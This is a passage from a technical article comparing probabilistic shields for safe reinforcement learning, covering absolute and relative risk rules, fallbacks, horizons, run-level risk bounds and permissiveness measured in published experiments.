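which is slightly less than the 0.03 risk of flying out. If $\lambda = 0.02$, neither action meets the bound and the fallback makes the drone hover. The shield repeats the calculation at the next step with the same result, so the drone never leaves. Its chance of crashing within 100 steps is 63%. With a horizon of four steps or more, flying out would be the safest action.

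*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Brorholt and colleagues, uses the margin rule as its fallback. When no action meets the bound, the shield allows the safest action and any others with risk up to $r^{\ast}(s) + \kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the drone could take actions with risk up to 0.0397, which would let it fly out.

The drawback is that the agent may take up to $\kappa$ of avoidable risk at every step it spends in these states, which are the most dangerous ones. Brorholt and colleagues keep this margin small by default, at 0.01, with a bound of 0.05 and a horizon of 100 steps. In one of their tests, on avoiding aircraft collisions, the shield used the fallback most of the time, so which actions it allowed depended mostly on the margin and not on the 5% bound.

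The remaining option is to raise $\lambda$. The lowest bound that allows any action in state $s$ is $r^{\ast}(s)$, so raising $\lambda$ to that value in $s$ alone is the same as allowing only the safest actions there. If $\lambda$ is raised everywhere, a bound of 0.4 chosen to accommodate one very dangerous state would also allow a 40% risk in states with a completely safe action. It would also no longer be the bound that a regulator or customer had agreed to. If the original bound was too low for the task, it's better to change it before the agent starts than to let the shield change it during a run.

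### The jump at the bound

Combining an absolute bound with a near-safest fallback can make the shield stricter in a safer state than in a more dangerous one. Suppose $\lambda = 0.05$ and the fallback margin is 0.02. In a state with $r^{\ast} = 0.049$, at least one action meets the bound, so the ceiling is 0.05. In a state with $r^{\ast} = 0.051$, no action meets it, so the fallback applies and the ceiling is 0.071. The shield therefore blocks an action with a risk of 0.06 in the first state but allows it in the second.

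A learning agent might exploit this. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.98 to a risky state where $r^{\ast} = 0.051$, and otherwise to a completely safe state. Over an unbounded horizon, the action's risk is $0.98 \times 0.051 \approx 0.04998$, so it meets the bound. If the extra freedom in the risky state lets the agent earn more reward, it has a reason to go there. A fallback to the safest action gives the agent a reason to avoid the risky state, because it would lose its freedom there.

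The jump is unavoidable if the shield never exceeds $\lambda$ where some action meets it and always offers the full margin $\kappa$ where none does. Just below the bound, the ceiling can be at most $\lambda$, and just above it, the ceiling must be more than $\lambda + \kappa$. A designer who wants a continuous ceiling has to give up one of these properties:

| Rule when $r^{\ast} > \lambda$ | Ceiling at $r^{\ast} = 0.049$ | Ceiling at $r^{\ast} = 0.051$ | What it gives up |
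|---|---|---|---|
| Full margin, $r^{\ast} + \kappa$ | 0.05 | 0.071 | Continuity |
| Safest actions only | 0.05 | 0.051 | Any choice of riskier actions |
| Gradual margin, $r^{\ast} + \min(\kappa, r^{\ast} - \lambda)$ | 0.05 | 0.052 | Most of the margin near the bound |
| Full margin in every state, even below $\lambda$ | 0.069 | 0.071 | The bound, where it is attainable |

The gradual margin seems the best compromise if the agent needs some choice in dangerous states. It keeps the bound wherever an action can meet it, and crossing it slightly gives the agent very little extra freedom.

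### Why relative rules always allow something

None of the three relative rules needs a fallback, because the safest action always passes. Jansen and colleagues prove that if every state in the original MDP has an available action, every state still has one after they add their shield.

This result guarantees only that the agent has an allowed action, which may still be unsafe. If the safest action has a risk of 0.9, all three rules allow it, and the agent has at most a 10% chance of staying safe. An absolute rule that falls back to the safest action would leave the agent with the same chance. The important difference between the rules is which other actions they allow in such a state.

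The violation-ratio rule allows every action once the lowest available risk, $r^{\ast}(s)$, reaches $\delta$, because $\delta \cdot r(s,a)$ can never exceed $\delta$. Iterative weakening lowers $\delta$ when the agent stops making progress, so the shield stops blocking at a lower risk. If $\delta$ drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the shield allows every action once $r^{\ast}(s)$ reaches 0.3. An agent surrounded by dangers may well be making little progress, so the shield could weaken when the agent most needs protection.

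The safety-ratio rule, by contrast, permits a smaller margin above the lowest available risk as the danger grows, so in the most dangerous states it allows only actions whose risk is close to that minimum.

### How the horizon creates the problem

The number of states where every action is risky depends partly on how far ahead the shield looks. Suppose the agent faces an unavoidable 1% chance of a crash at every step. Over a horizon of $h$ steps, the lowest available risk is

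$$r^{\ast}_h = 1 - 0.99^h.$$

Even when the danger per step is constant, the lowest available risk grows with the horizon, from 0.049 for five steps to 0.059 for six. An absolute rule with $\lambda = 0.05$ therefore allows the safest action with a five-step horizon but blocks every action with a six-step horizon. At 69 steps, the lowest available risk passes 0.5, and a violation-ratio rule with $\delta = 0.5$ no longer blocks any action.

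To compare the rules, suppose the agent can also take an action with a higher chance $q$ of an immediate crash. If it survives, it returns to the 1% risk per step. The action's total risk is $1 - (1-q) \cdot 0.99^{h-1}$. The table gives the largest $q$ that each rule allows.

| Horizon | $r^{\ast}$ | Absolute, $\lambda = 0.05$ | Violation ratio, $\delta = 0.5$ | Safety ratio, $\rho = 0.95$ | Margin, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
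|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0.049 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0.059 | Nothing allowed | 7.2% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 30 | 0.260 | Nothing allowed | 35.8% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 69 | 0.500 | Nothing allowed | 100% | 6.0% | 10.9% |

The violation-ratio rule changes the most as the horizon grows. It is the strictest rule with a one-step horizon, but at 30 steps it accepts a 35.8% chance of an immediate crash. Unavoidable future risk then makes up so much of $r(s,a)$ that a large immediate danger no longer changes the ratio enough for the rule to block the action.

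The margin rule also becomes more permissive, though more slowly. A chance of crashing immediately adds less to the total risk when the agent would probably crash later anyway, so a fixed margin of 0.05 allows actions with a higher chance of an immediate crash. At 299 steps, the margin rule no longer blocks any actions.

The safety-ratio rule gives the same answer at every finite horizon. Its condition is

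$$(1-q) \cdot 0.99^{h-1} \ge \rho \cdot 0.99^h,$$

and dividing both sides by $0.99^{h-1}$ leaves $q \le 1 - 0.99\rho$, which does not contain $h$. With $\rho = 0.95$, the limit is just under 6%. The cancellation works because the future danger is the same after every action that the agent survives. Where actions lead to places with different dangers, the horizon does affect the result. Still, for tasks with a constant background risk, this is a strong reason to prefer the safety ratio to the other relative rules.

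None of the four rules works in this example with an infinite horizon. Every action has a risk of 1, so the absolute rule allows no actions and the relative rules allow all of them. Even the safety ratio fails, because every action has zero chance of staying safe forever. Jansen and colleagues use finite horizons partly for this reason.

### How an allowed action can lead to a dangerous state

When an infinite horizon is workable, such as for a manoeuvre that ends, an absolute bound limits how often an allowed action can lead to a very dangerous state. An action's risk over an infinite horizon is the average of the lowest risk available in each possible next state, weighted by the probability of reaching that state.

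If $r(s,a) \le 0.05$, the action has a probability of at most 0.1 of leading to a state with $r^{\ast}(s') \ge 0.5$. If the probability were higher, those states alone would contribute more than $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ to the average. These states include immediate failures, since a bad state has a risk of 1. In general, if $r(s,a) \le \lambda$, the probability of reaching a state whose lowest risk is at least $x$ is at most $\lambda/x$.

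If the agent takes only the safest actions after this one, its chance of ever reaching a state with a lowest risk of 0.5 or more is still at most 10%, because its chance of failure from any such state is at least 50%. An agent that keeps choosing riskier actions can exceed 10%, even if every action meets the bound when the agent takes it.

Most shields have a rolling horizon, which weakens the limit further. A shield with a ten-step horizon calculates an action's risk from the nine-step risks of the next states, but once the agent reaches one of those states, the shield looks ten steps ahead again. Suppose an action always leads to a corridor where a crash is unavoidable after exactly ten steps. Before the agent takes that action, the crash is eleven steps away, so its calculated risk is 0. One step later, every action has a risk of 1. The first action's risk is still the average of the nine-step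 risks, but this doesn't limit the ten-step risks that the shield uses next.

Könighofer and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. They recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two adjacent decision points, so that the calculation reaches at least the next decision, but a trap may lie much further ahead. Brorholt and colleagues built an environment where the agent chooses between two roads and must then follow its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other is dangerous but offers a higher reward. The final policy had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe run with horizons of 6 to 75 steps, and no chance of one with horizons of 100 steps or more.

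For a task with a known end, the shield can instead count down the remaining steps, using the 100-step risks when 100 steps are left, the 99-step risks one step later, and so on. The average then uses the same risks as the shield, so the 10% limit holds again. Value iteration already calculates the risks for every shorter horizon, so a countdown requires more storage but no extra passes.

### Impossible tasks and bad luck

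A countdown can also show that a task is impossible under the chosen bound. If each step of a 100-step mission carries an unavoidable 1% risk, the lowest possible risk at the start is 0.634. No policy can keep the risk below 5%, so an absolute rule with that bound allows no action at the first step. With a rolling five-step horizon, the lowest available risk is 0.049 at every step, so the same rule always allows the safest action, even though the agent has at least a 63% chance of crashing before the mission ends.

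Heck and colleagues exclude impossible tasks by assuming that at least one policy keeps the probability of ever reaching a bad state within the run-level bound $\nu$. A designer can check this before deployment by comparing $\nu$ with the lowest available risk in the initial state, provided that the horizon covers the whole run. If the lowest risk exceeds $\nu$, the designer needs to change the task, the equipment or the bound, because a fallback would only let the agent start a mission that cannot meet its specification.

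An agent can also run out of allowed actions during a task that was feasible at the start. Suppose its first action has a 0.1 probability of leading to a state where even the safest action has a risk of 0.5, and otherwise leads to complete safety. The first action has a risk of 0.05 and meets the bound, but if the agent reaches the risky state, no action there does. The original 0.05 already included this possibility, so reaching that state does not show that the bound was wrong or that the shield failed. The sensible response is to use a fallback to limit the damage.

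If the agent runs out of allowed actions much more often than the model predicts for its policy, the model probably underestimates the danger.

Relative rules provide no such warning. With a margin of 0.05, a shield allows both actions in a state whether their risks are 0 and 0.05 or 0.90 and 0.95. An operator who sees only the list of allowed actions cannot tell that both actions are very risky in the second case.

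This is easy to fix, because a shield with a relative rule has already calculated $r^{\ast}(s)$. A designer can use the relative rule to decide which actions to allow and an absolute bound to decide when to alert someone. A shield that uses an absolute rule with a fallback should also record each use of the fallback, since otherwise the agent carries on and no one is warned. Brorholt and colleagues track how often their shield uses its fallback in each training run, and Zhong and colleagues' robot saves its recent observations whenever it asks a person for help.

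## From the risk of one action to the risk of a whole run

Neither the absolute rule nor any of the relative rules ensures that the whole run has a risk of at most 5%, even if every allowed action has a risk of at most 5%. The risk of each action is calculated for the safest continuation, but at the next state the agent may choose any action that passes the shield's test, including one that is riskier than necessary.

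### How allowed risks add up

The small MDP of Heck and colleagues, in which the agent first chooses between α and β, shows how this happens. In the second state, the agent can choose action γ, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a third state, or a safe action, which always leads to the third state. In the third state, the agent has no choice, and the run ends badly with probability 0.1.

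The lowest available risk is therefore 0.1 in all three states. Actions α and γ each have a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. The absolute rule with $\lambda = 0.2$ allows both of them. The violation-ratio rule with $\delta = 0.5$ has a ceiling of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and allows both as well. An agent that takes both reaches a bad state with probability

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271.$$

Both risk calculations were correct. After α, the agent could have kept the total risk at 0.19 by taking the safe action in the second state, but the shield did not require it to. In a longer chain with ten such choices, every risky action still has a risk of 0.19, and an agent that takes all ten has a 69% chance of failing.

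There is an exact formula for how the risks combine. The risk of the whole run is the lowest available risk at the start, plus the avoidable risk of each choice, $r(s,a) - r^{\ast}(s)$, multiplied by the probability that the agent gets to make that choice. In the chain, this gives

$$0.1 + 1 \times 0.09 + 0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.271.$$

The formula holds if the action risks cover the whole rest of the run, which they do with an infinite horizon or a countdown. Under the same condition, each of the four rules limits the run's risk, but the limit loosens as the number of decisions, $N$, grows. The margin rule lets each decision add as much as $\varepsilon$ to the run's risk. The safety-ratio rule keeps at least a share $\rho$ of the best achievable safety at each decision, so at least $\rho^N$ of it remains after $N$ decisions. The last column of the table gives the setting that would guarantee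 a run-level risk of at most 5% over 100 decisions if the lowest available risk in the initial state, $r_0$, were 0.

| Rule | Limit on the run's risk | Limit in the chain ($N = 2$) | Setting for 5% over 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $N\lambda$, if $r_0 \le \lambda$ | 0.4 for $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.0005$ |
| Violation ratio | $r_0/\delta^N$ | 0.4 for $\delta = 0.5$ | Any positive $\delta$ |
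| Safety ratio | $1 - \rho^N(1 - r_0)$ | 0.271 for $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.9995$ |
| Margin | $r_0 + N\varepsilon$ | 0.3 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ |

The settings for the absolute, safety-ratio and margin rules are so strict that the shield would allow little besides the safest actions. The effect of the violation-ratio rule depends on the lowest risk available at the start. If that risk is zero, the limit stays at zero and the rule keeps the agent in states with no risk. If it is 0.01, the limit for $\delta = 0.5$ doubles with every decision and passes 1 at the seventh.

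With a rolling horizon, which can miss dangers further ahead, even these limits fail.

### Testing a rule against a run-level bound

Since a per-state rule cannot be expected to meet a run-level bound $\nu$ exactly, Heck and colleagues also define two weaker requirements.

Weak safety requires that some policy with a total risk of at most $\nu$ agrees with all the choices the agent has made so far, after any changes by the shield. If no such policy exists, the run has already broken the bound, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Weak permissiveness allows the shield to change a choice only if some policy with a total risk above $\nu$ agrees with everything the agent has chosen up to that point.

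Heck and colleagues prove that the violation-ratio rule can fail either requirement, for any $\delta$ and $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof uses two MDPs, each with a single decision.

The violation-ratio rule is not weakly permissive. Suppose that the bound $\nu$ is 0.1 and the agent can choose between an action with a risk of 0.1 and one with no risk. No policy can exceed the bound, so a shield doesn't need to block either action. But the rule blocks the riskier action for every positive $\delta$, because the lowest available risk is zero.

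For weak safety, suppose instead that the safest action has a risk of exactly $\nu$ and the other action has a risk of

$$x = \min\left\{\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{\delta}},\ \sqrt{\nu}\right\}.$$

With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, $x$ is about 0.141. The rule allows this action because half of 0.141 is less than 0.1. But once the agent takes it, no later choice can bring the run's risk below about 14.1%, which is above $\nu$. Dividing $\nu$ by $\sqrt{\delta}$ places $x$ above $\nu$ but below the rule's ceiling of $\nu/\delta$. The alternative value $\sqrt{\nu}$ is for small $\delta$, when $\nu/\sqrt{\delta}$ could exceed the maximum probability of 1.

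Heck and colleagues prove this only for the violation ratio, but the same requirements are easy to apply to the absolute rule. If $\lambda = \nu$, the rule blocks the action with a risk of 0.141, so a single decision at the start cannot break the bound. But in the chain with $\lambda = \nu = 0.2$, the rule allows α and then γ, which together give a risk of 0.271, so the absolute rule fails weak safety.

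It fails weak permissiveness in states that the agent rarely reaches. Suppose a run has a probability of 0.01 of leading to a state with a completely safe action and an action with a risk of 0.5, and otherwise involves no danger. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the absolute rule blocks the risky action. Yet even an agent that always took it would fail in only

$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$$

of its runs, far below $\nu = 0.2$. The rule compares 0.5 with the bound because the action's risk is calculated as if the agent were certain to be in that state.

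The margin rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the safety-ratio rule with $\rho = 0.9$ fail on the same two examples. Both rules allow α and γ in the chain and block the risky action in the rare state. Changing the parameter cannot fix both failures. The margin rule would allow the action in the rare state only with a margin of at least 0.5, which would also allow far more risk in the states that the agent visits all the time.

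Part of the problem is that these rules depend only on the current state. In the chain with $\nu = 0.2$, γ is acceptable after β, for a total of 0.19, but not after α. Any such rule has to treat both cases alike, so it can stay within the bound only by always blocking α or always blocking γ.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Adding memory to the shield solves the problem in the chain, but not in every MDP. An ideal shield would keep every policy within $\nu$ and never change the choices of a policy that is already within $\nu$. The classical shield does both for $\nu = 0$. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield can do both.

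In this example, $\nu = 0.5$. The agent enters a left or right room, each with probability 0.5. In each room, it can choose a safe action or an action that always leads to a bad state. The proof uses three policies.

| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Risk of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Fatal action | Safe action | 0.5 |
| R | Safe action | Fatal action | 0.5 |
| B | Fatal action | Fatal action | 1 |

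Policies L and R are within the bound, so an ideal shield must leave them unchanged. Policy B exceeds the bound, so the shield must change B's choice in at least one room.

Suppose the shield changes B's choice in the left room, based on the information that the agent has entered that room and proposes the fatal action. An agent that follows L gives the shield the same information, so the shield also changes L's choice, although L is safe. If the shield instead changes B's choice in the right room, it interferes with R for the same reason. Every shield that stops B therefore interferes with a safe policy.

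Adding a first step extends the argument to other bounds. For $\nu = 0.1$, the agent reaches the two rooms with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays safe, so policies L and R have a risk of 0.1 and B has a risk of 0.2. For $\nu = 0.8$, the run fails immediately with probability 0.6 and reaches the rooms with probability 0.4, so L and R have a risk of 0.8 and B has a risk of 1.

The threshold $\nu$ limits the average risk over all possible runs, but the shield observes only the current one. Whether the fatal action in the left room is acceptable therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the right room. With $\nu = 0$ this dependence disappears, because an average of risks is zero only if every risk is zero, so a shield can check each branch separately.

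The proof also relies on the shield being independent of the agent's policy. A program that could read the agent's plans for both rooms could tell L from B. This would help little with a learning agent, because its policy keeps changing and it may have no reliable plan for rooms it has not visited. Any shield for a run-level bound therefore has to interfere with some safe policies, let some unsafe ones through, or require more information from the agent.

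### Bounding the run in advance

Jansen and colleagues considered worst-case values, which assume the worst action at every later step. If the first action of a run has a worst-case risk of at most $\lambda$, the whole run is guaranteed to have a risk of at most $\lambda$, whatever the agent does next. In the chain with $\lambda = 0.2$, this test blocks α (worst-case risk 0.271) and allows β (worst-case risk 0.19). After β, it also allows γ.

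The drawback is that the agent can never take α, even if it would have taken the safe action afterwards, for a total risk of 0.19. In the two-room example with a limit of 0.5, no action at the start meets the limit, because the only one available has a worst-case risk of 1.

A fallback to the safest action lets the agent continue in such a state, but it can destroy the guarantee. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the initial state has a single action, which leads to state A or state B with equal probability. In A, the agent faces an unavoidable risk of 0.2. In B, it can choose between no risk and a risk of 0.1. The initial action has a worst-case risk of

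$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15,$$

so it fails the test and the shield uses its fallback. If the agent arrives in B, the action with a risk of 0.1 passes the test there. An agent that takes it has a run-level risk of 0.15, although it could have kept to 0.1. The test in B starts afresh with the full bound and takes no account of the risk in A.

Another approach is to give each time step its own share of the bound. In the shield of *RECREG* (2026), the agent may act at step $t$ only if a backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk below a budget $\epsilon_t$. If the budgets add up to at most $\nu$, the risk of the whole run is also at most $\nu$. The proof splits the run at the last step where the agent, rather than the backup policy, chose the action. From then on, the backup policy keeps the risk below that step's budget, and the budgets of the earlier steps cover the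 risk before it.

This is the absolute rule with a bound that changes over time, and it is simple to apply. But adding the budgets counts unavoidable risk again at every step. To allow both α and γ in the chain, each step would need a budget just above 0.19, for a total above 0.38, while the actual risk is 0.271. In a run of unlimited length, the budgets also have to shrink. If each is half the previous one, starting from $\nu/2$, the tenth step has a budget of $\nu/1024$.

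### Keeping a tally along the path

The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues avoids this double counting by adding up only avoidable risk. At each step, it takes the avoidable risk of the agent's choice and multiplies it by the probability of the path that the agent has followed so far. The sum of these products is the incurred risk:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(\text{path to } s_k)\,\bigl(r(s_k,d_k) - r^{\ast}(s_k)\bigr).$$

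Here $d_k$ is the agent's choice at step $k$. It may be a random mixture of actions, in which case $r(s_k,d_k)$ is the average of their risks. The shield allows a choice if the incurred risk, including that choice, is at most $\nu - r^{\ast}(s_0)$. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions. The shield has to store only two numbers, the running tally of incurred risk and the probability of the path.

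Heck and colleagues work through the first step of the chain with $\nu = 0.2$. The lowest available risk at the start is 0.1, which leaves a budget of 0.1. Suppose the agent chooses α or β with equal probability. The average risk of this choice is

$$0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.145,$$

so its incurred risk is 0.045 and the shield allows it. An agent that always chose α would incur 0.09, which is also within the budget. Taking γ next would add $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$ and bring the tally to 0.171, so the shield would block γ.

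The optimistic shield never changes the choices of a policy that is within $\nu$, and it has the weak safety property. In the rare state, for example, it allows the action with a risk of 0.5 because that action adds only 0.005 to the tally. However, it lacks the guarantee for the run, because the tally covers the path the agent followed and assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every other path.

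Following the mixed choice of α and β one step further shows the consequence. If the agent took α and survived, the path has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. Taking γ adds $0.45 \times 0.09 = 0.0405$, for a total of 0.0855. If the agent took β, γ adds $0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.045$, for a total of 0.09. Both totals are within the budget of 0.1, so the shield allows γ in either case. But the two additions belong to the same policy, whose risk is

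$$0.1 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.2305.$$

The excess can be much larger. With ten equally likely rooms and $\nu = 0.1$, a fatal action in any one room adds exactly 0.1 to the tally. The shield allows it in every room, and an agent that always takes it is certain to fail. Something similar happens in long runs. After ten events with two equally likely outcomes each, any given path has a probability of one in 1,024, so even a certain crash at that point adds less than 0.001. This shield therefore stops blocking anything sooner in environments with more randomness.

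The pessimistic shield of Heck and colleagues makes the opposite assumption about the paths the agent didn't follow. It starts from the worst policy, which has a risk of 0.271 in the chain, and records how much each choice lowers the worst-case risk, again weighted by the probability of the path. With $\nu = 0.2$, the agent's choices have to lower this risk by at least $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$ in total before the shield allows it to take risks.

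An equal mixture of α and β has a worst-case risk of 0.2305, the same risk that an agent can actually reach under the optimistic shield. The mixture saves only 0.0405 of risk, so the pessimistic shield rejects it and makes the agent take β. Taking β saves 0.081, which is enough to let the agent take γ next.

This tally keeps every policy within $\nu$. It also fixes the failure of the worst-case test with a fallback. In the example with states A and B, the agent needs to save 0.05 but has saved nothing when it reaches B, so the pessimistic shield blocks the action with a risk of 0.1 at B and keeps the run's risk at 0.1.

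The pessimistic shield leaves the agent little freedom. In the two-room example, it blocks the fatal action in both rooms because, in each room, it assumes that the agent would have taken the fatal action in the other. A safe choice on an improbable path also lowers the total risk very little, so in a long run with many chance events, the agent may never lower it enough to be allowed a risky action. In the experiments of Heck and colleagues, this shield allowed about as much as the classical one.

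### Deciding where to allow the risk

The pessimistic shield is stricter than it needs to be. In the two-room example, a shield can allow the fatal action in the left room if it always blocks the fatal action in the right room, because the risk of the run is then at most 0.5. Such a shield can't allow anything more without breaking the bound.

Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. It keeps every policy within $\nu$, and no other safe shield allows all of the same policies and at least one more. There are usually many saturated shields. One allows the fatal action only on the left, another only on the right, and others divide the risk. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, a shield can let the agent take the fatal action with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1-p$ on the right, because

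$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5.$$

The optimistic shield is unsafe because it allows every choice that at least one saturated shield allows, and so combines permissions that are safe separately but not together.

A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every attainable bound, but the proof does not show how to construct one. Someone also has to decide where the agent may take risks. Heck and colleagues use data to make that decision. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of an agent's choices and the history that led to each one. For each choice, they calculate the risk of the most dangerous policy that the shield would allow with this choice added. If that risk is at most $\nu$, they add the choice, and otherwise they leave it out.

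The shield is safe at every stage and comes closer to a saturated shield as the log grows. However, the order of the log matters. If the fatal action in the left room comes first, it uses up the whole bound and leaves none of it for the right room, even if the agent would have earned more reward there. The log may also have to be long, because a permission normally applies to one exact history.

Heck and colleagues also construct memoryless shields, which need less data because they allow or block a choice based only on the current state, regardless of how the agent got there. These shields can be stricter. For example, in the chain with $\nu = 0.2$, a memoryless shield cannot let the agent freely use both α and γ.

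Their online version starts without a log and updates the shield after every run. It blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it, and may allow it in later runs. Updating during a run is unsafe, though it would seem more efficient. Suppose an agent with policy B enters the left room. The current shield allows no fatal action on the right, so allowing the one on the left keeps the calculated risk at 0.5. If the agent had entered the right room, the shield would have allowed the fatal action there for the same reason. The agent could therefore take the fatal action in whichever room it entered, and would always fail.

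### Letting the agent divide its allowance

A shield needs to choose where to allow risk only because the agent does not specify what it would do on other paths. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) make the agent commit to this in advance. They extend the state with a number $q$, the highest probability of failure allowed from that point on. Its initial value is $\nu$.

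When the agent acts, it chooses an action, or a mixture of actions, and also an allowance $q'(s')$ for each possible next state $s'$. The shield enforces two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge r^{\ast}(s').$$

The average of the new allowances may not exceed the current allowance. When the agent uses a mixture of actions, the average also covers those actions. Each state must receive at least its lowest available risk, which is 1 for a bad state, because the agent could not keep to a smaller allowance.

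In the chain with $\nu = 0.2$, taking α uses 0.1 for the immediate danger and leaves 0.1 for the second state. The agent reaches that state with probability 0.9, so the allowance there is at most $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.111$. Always taking γ there would need 0.19, so the agent may take it only about 12% of the time and must take the safe action otherwise. If the agent takes β instead of α, it keeps the whole 0.2 and may take γ freely.

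The guarantee follows by induction on the number of steps. A state's allowance is at least the average of the allowances in the next states. So if those allowances are upper limits on the risk over the next $n$ steps, the current allowance is an upper limit over $n + 1$ steps. This holds for every $n$, so the risk of the whole run is at most the initial allowance, $\nu$.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if the lowest available risks are exact, the best policy under their shield earns as much reward as the best of all policies within $\nu$. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the agent has to supply more information. In the two-room example, it has to set a risk allowance for each room while it could still enter either one. Policy L corresponds to an allowance of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and policy R to the reverse. Policy B would need an allowance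 of 1 in both rooms, and their average is twice the initial 0.5.

The method has several drawbacks. The shield requires knowledge of every transition probability that affects safety, as most shields do. The agent must learn how to divide its allowance as well as how to act. This enlarges the state and action spaces, because an allowance can take any value between the lowest available risk and 1. An existing agent that outputs only an ordinary action cannot use the shield without changes.

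Over an infinite horizon, ordinary value iteration approaches $r^{\ast}(s)$ from below, so stopping early gives values that are too low. An agent could then assign a state an allowance that no policy can meet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant, interval iteration, which also calculates an upper bound, and they build the shield from that bound. The reward approaches the optimum as the upper bounds become more accurate, if at least one policy has a risk strictly below $\nu$.

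The experiments tested the method in six simulated environments with run-level bounds from 0.1% to 5%. One was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, even with the coins left out. The shielded agents kept to their bounds throughout training. In most environments, they learned slightly more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield. The delay was much longer on two grids where the shortest route crossed lava and the agent had to find a bridge or a way around.

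*ProSh* (2025) extends the idea of an allowance to agents without a known model. Its allowance limits the expected discounted cost, which gives later accidents less weight, and the guarantee is only approximate. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the run, and each step reduces the weight of future costs by 1%. A crash after 100 steps then counts as 0.37 of an immediate one, so a cost limit of 0.05 would allow such a crash with a probability of almost 14%. The limit therefore does not guarantee that the risk of the run stays within 5%.

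## How much freedom the rules leave in experiments

A shield that allows only the safest actions meets every run-level bound that any shield can meet. Designers choose looser rules to give the agent more freedom, so comparing rules requires measuring freedom as well as risk. Few experiments do this. Heck and colleagues compare two relative rules with the classical shield, while older studies mostly compare shielded agents with unshielded ones.

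### Three measures of permissiveness

Permissiveness can mean the share of the agent's choices a shield allows, the set of policies it leaves unchanged, or the reward the agent earns behind it. These measures can give different results. Suppose a run leads with equal probability to state X or state Y, where the agent makes one choice. In X, a slow action has no risk and a fast one has a risk of 0.04. In Y, the slow action has a risk of 0.2 and the fast one 0.3. The agent always proposes the fast action.

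| | Violation ratio, $\delta = 0.6$ | Margin, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast action in X | Blocked | Allowed |
| Fast action in Y | Allowed | Blocked |
| Share of choices allowed | 50% | 50% |
| Risk of the run | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Here, an absolute rule with $\lambda = 0.05$ and a fallback to the safest action allows the same actions as the margin rule, as does a safety ratio with $\rho = 0.95$.

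The two shields in the table allow the same share of choices. Neither is more permissive in terms of policies, because the margin rule changes a policy that goes fast only in Y, and the violation ratio changes one that goes fast only in X, while each leaves the other policy unchanged. The reward under each shield depends on the task. If the fast action saves one minute in X and five in Y, the agent saves an average of 2.5 minutes under the violation ratio and half a minute under the margin rule.

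The share of choices that a shield blocks is easy to count, but it treats all blocked choices alike. A shield that blocks 1% of choices may block the only move that reaches the target. Comparing the sets of policies that shields allow doesn't depend on the agent, which makes it useful in proofs, but it leaves many pairs of shields unranked. Heck and colleagues contrast this comparison with research on permissive controllers, which gives each controller a single score so that any two can be compared. Reward is usually what the user cares about, but it also depends on the learning algorithm and on how long the agent trains.

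All three measures should be reported with the violation rate, because switching the shield off raises the share of allowed choices to 100% and leaves every policy unchanged. In the example, it would also save the most time, but it would raise the risk of the run to 0.17.

### Four models and three agents

Heck and colleagues tested eight shields on four models. One is a corridor, a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. In the power-management model, a device serves as many requests as it can before its battery runs out. In the other two, a drone makes deliveries on a grid of 13 by 8 or 21 by 15 cells, with fixed obstacles and a zone where it can crash into other drones.

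Each model had three agents. The greedy agent maximized reward and ignored safety, the timid agent had learned from rewards that favoured safe choices, and the random agent gave every available action the same probability. The table shows each agent's probability of reaching a bad state without a shield.

| Model | States | Greedy | Timid | Random | Run-level bounds $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
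| Corridor | 15 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.733 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Power management | 797 | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.131 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 |
| Small drone grid | 1,859 | 0.240 | 0.014 | 0.962 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 |
| Large drone grid | 87,000 | 0.912 | 0.016 | About 1 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 |

This gives 36 combinations of model, agent and bound. For each one, Heck and colleagues report the shielded agent's probability of reaching a bad state and the share of its choices in the first 50 steps that the shield allowed. They do not report reward.

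The share of choices a shield allows depends heavily on the agent. On the large drone grid, the same classical shield allowed 16.0% of the greedy agent's choices, 76.2% of the random agent's and 98.7% of the timid agent's. The share also depends on what the agent does after the shield blocks it. In the corridor, the classical shield allowed 2.0% of the greedy agent's choices, or one in 50, which would fit an agent that makes one allowed move and then keeps proposing a blocked one for the rest of the episode.

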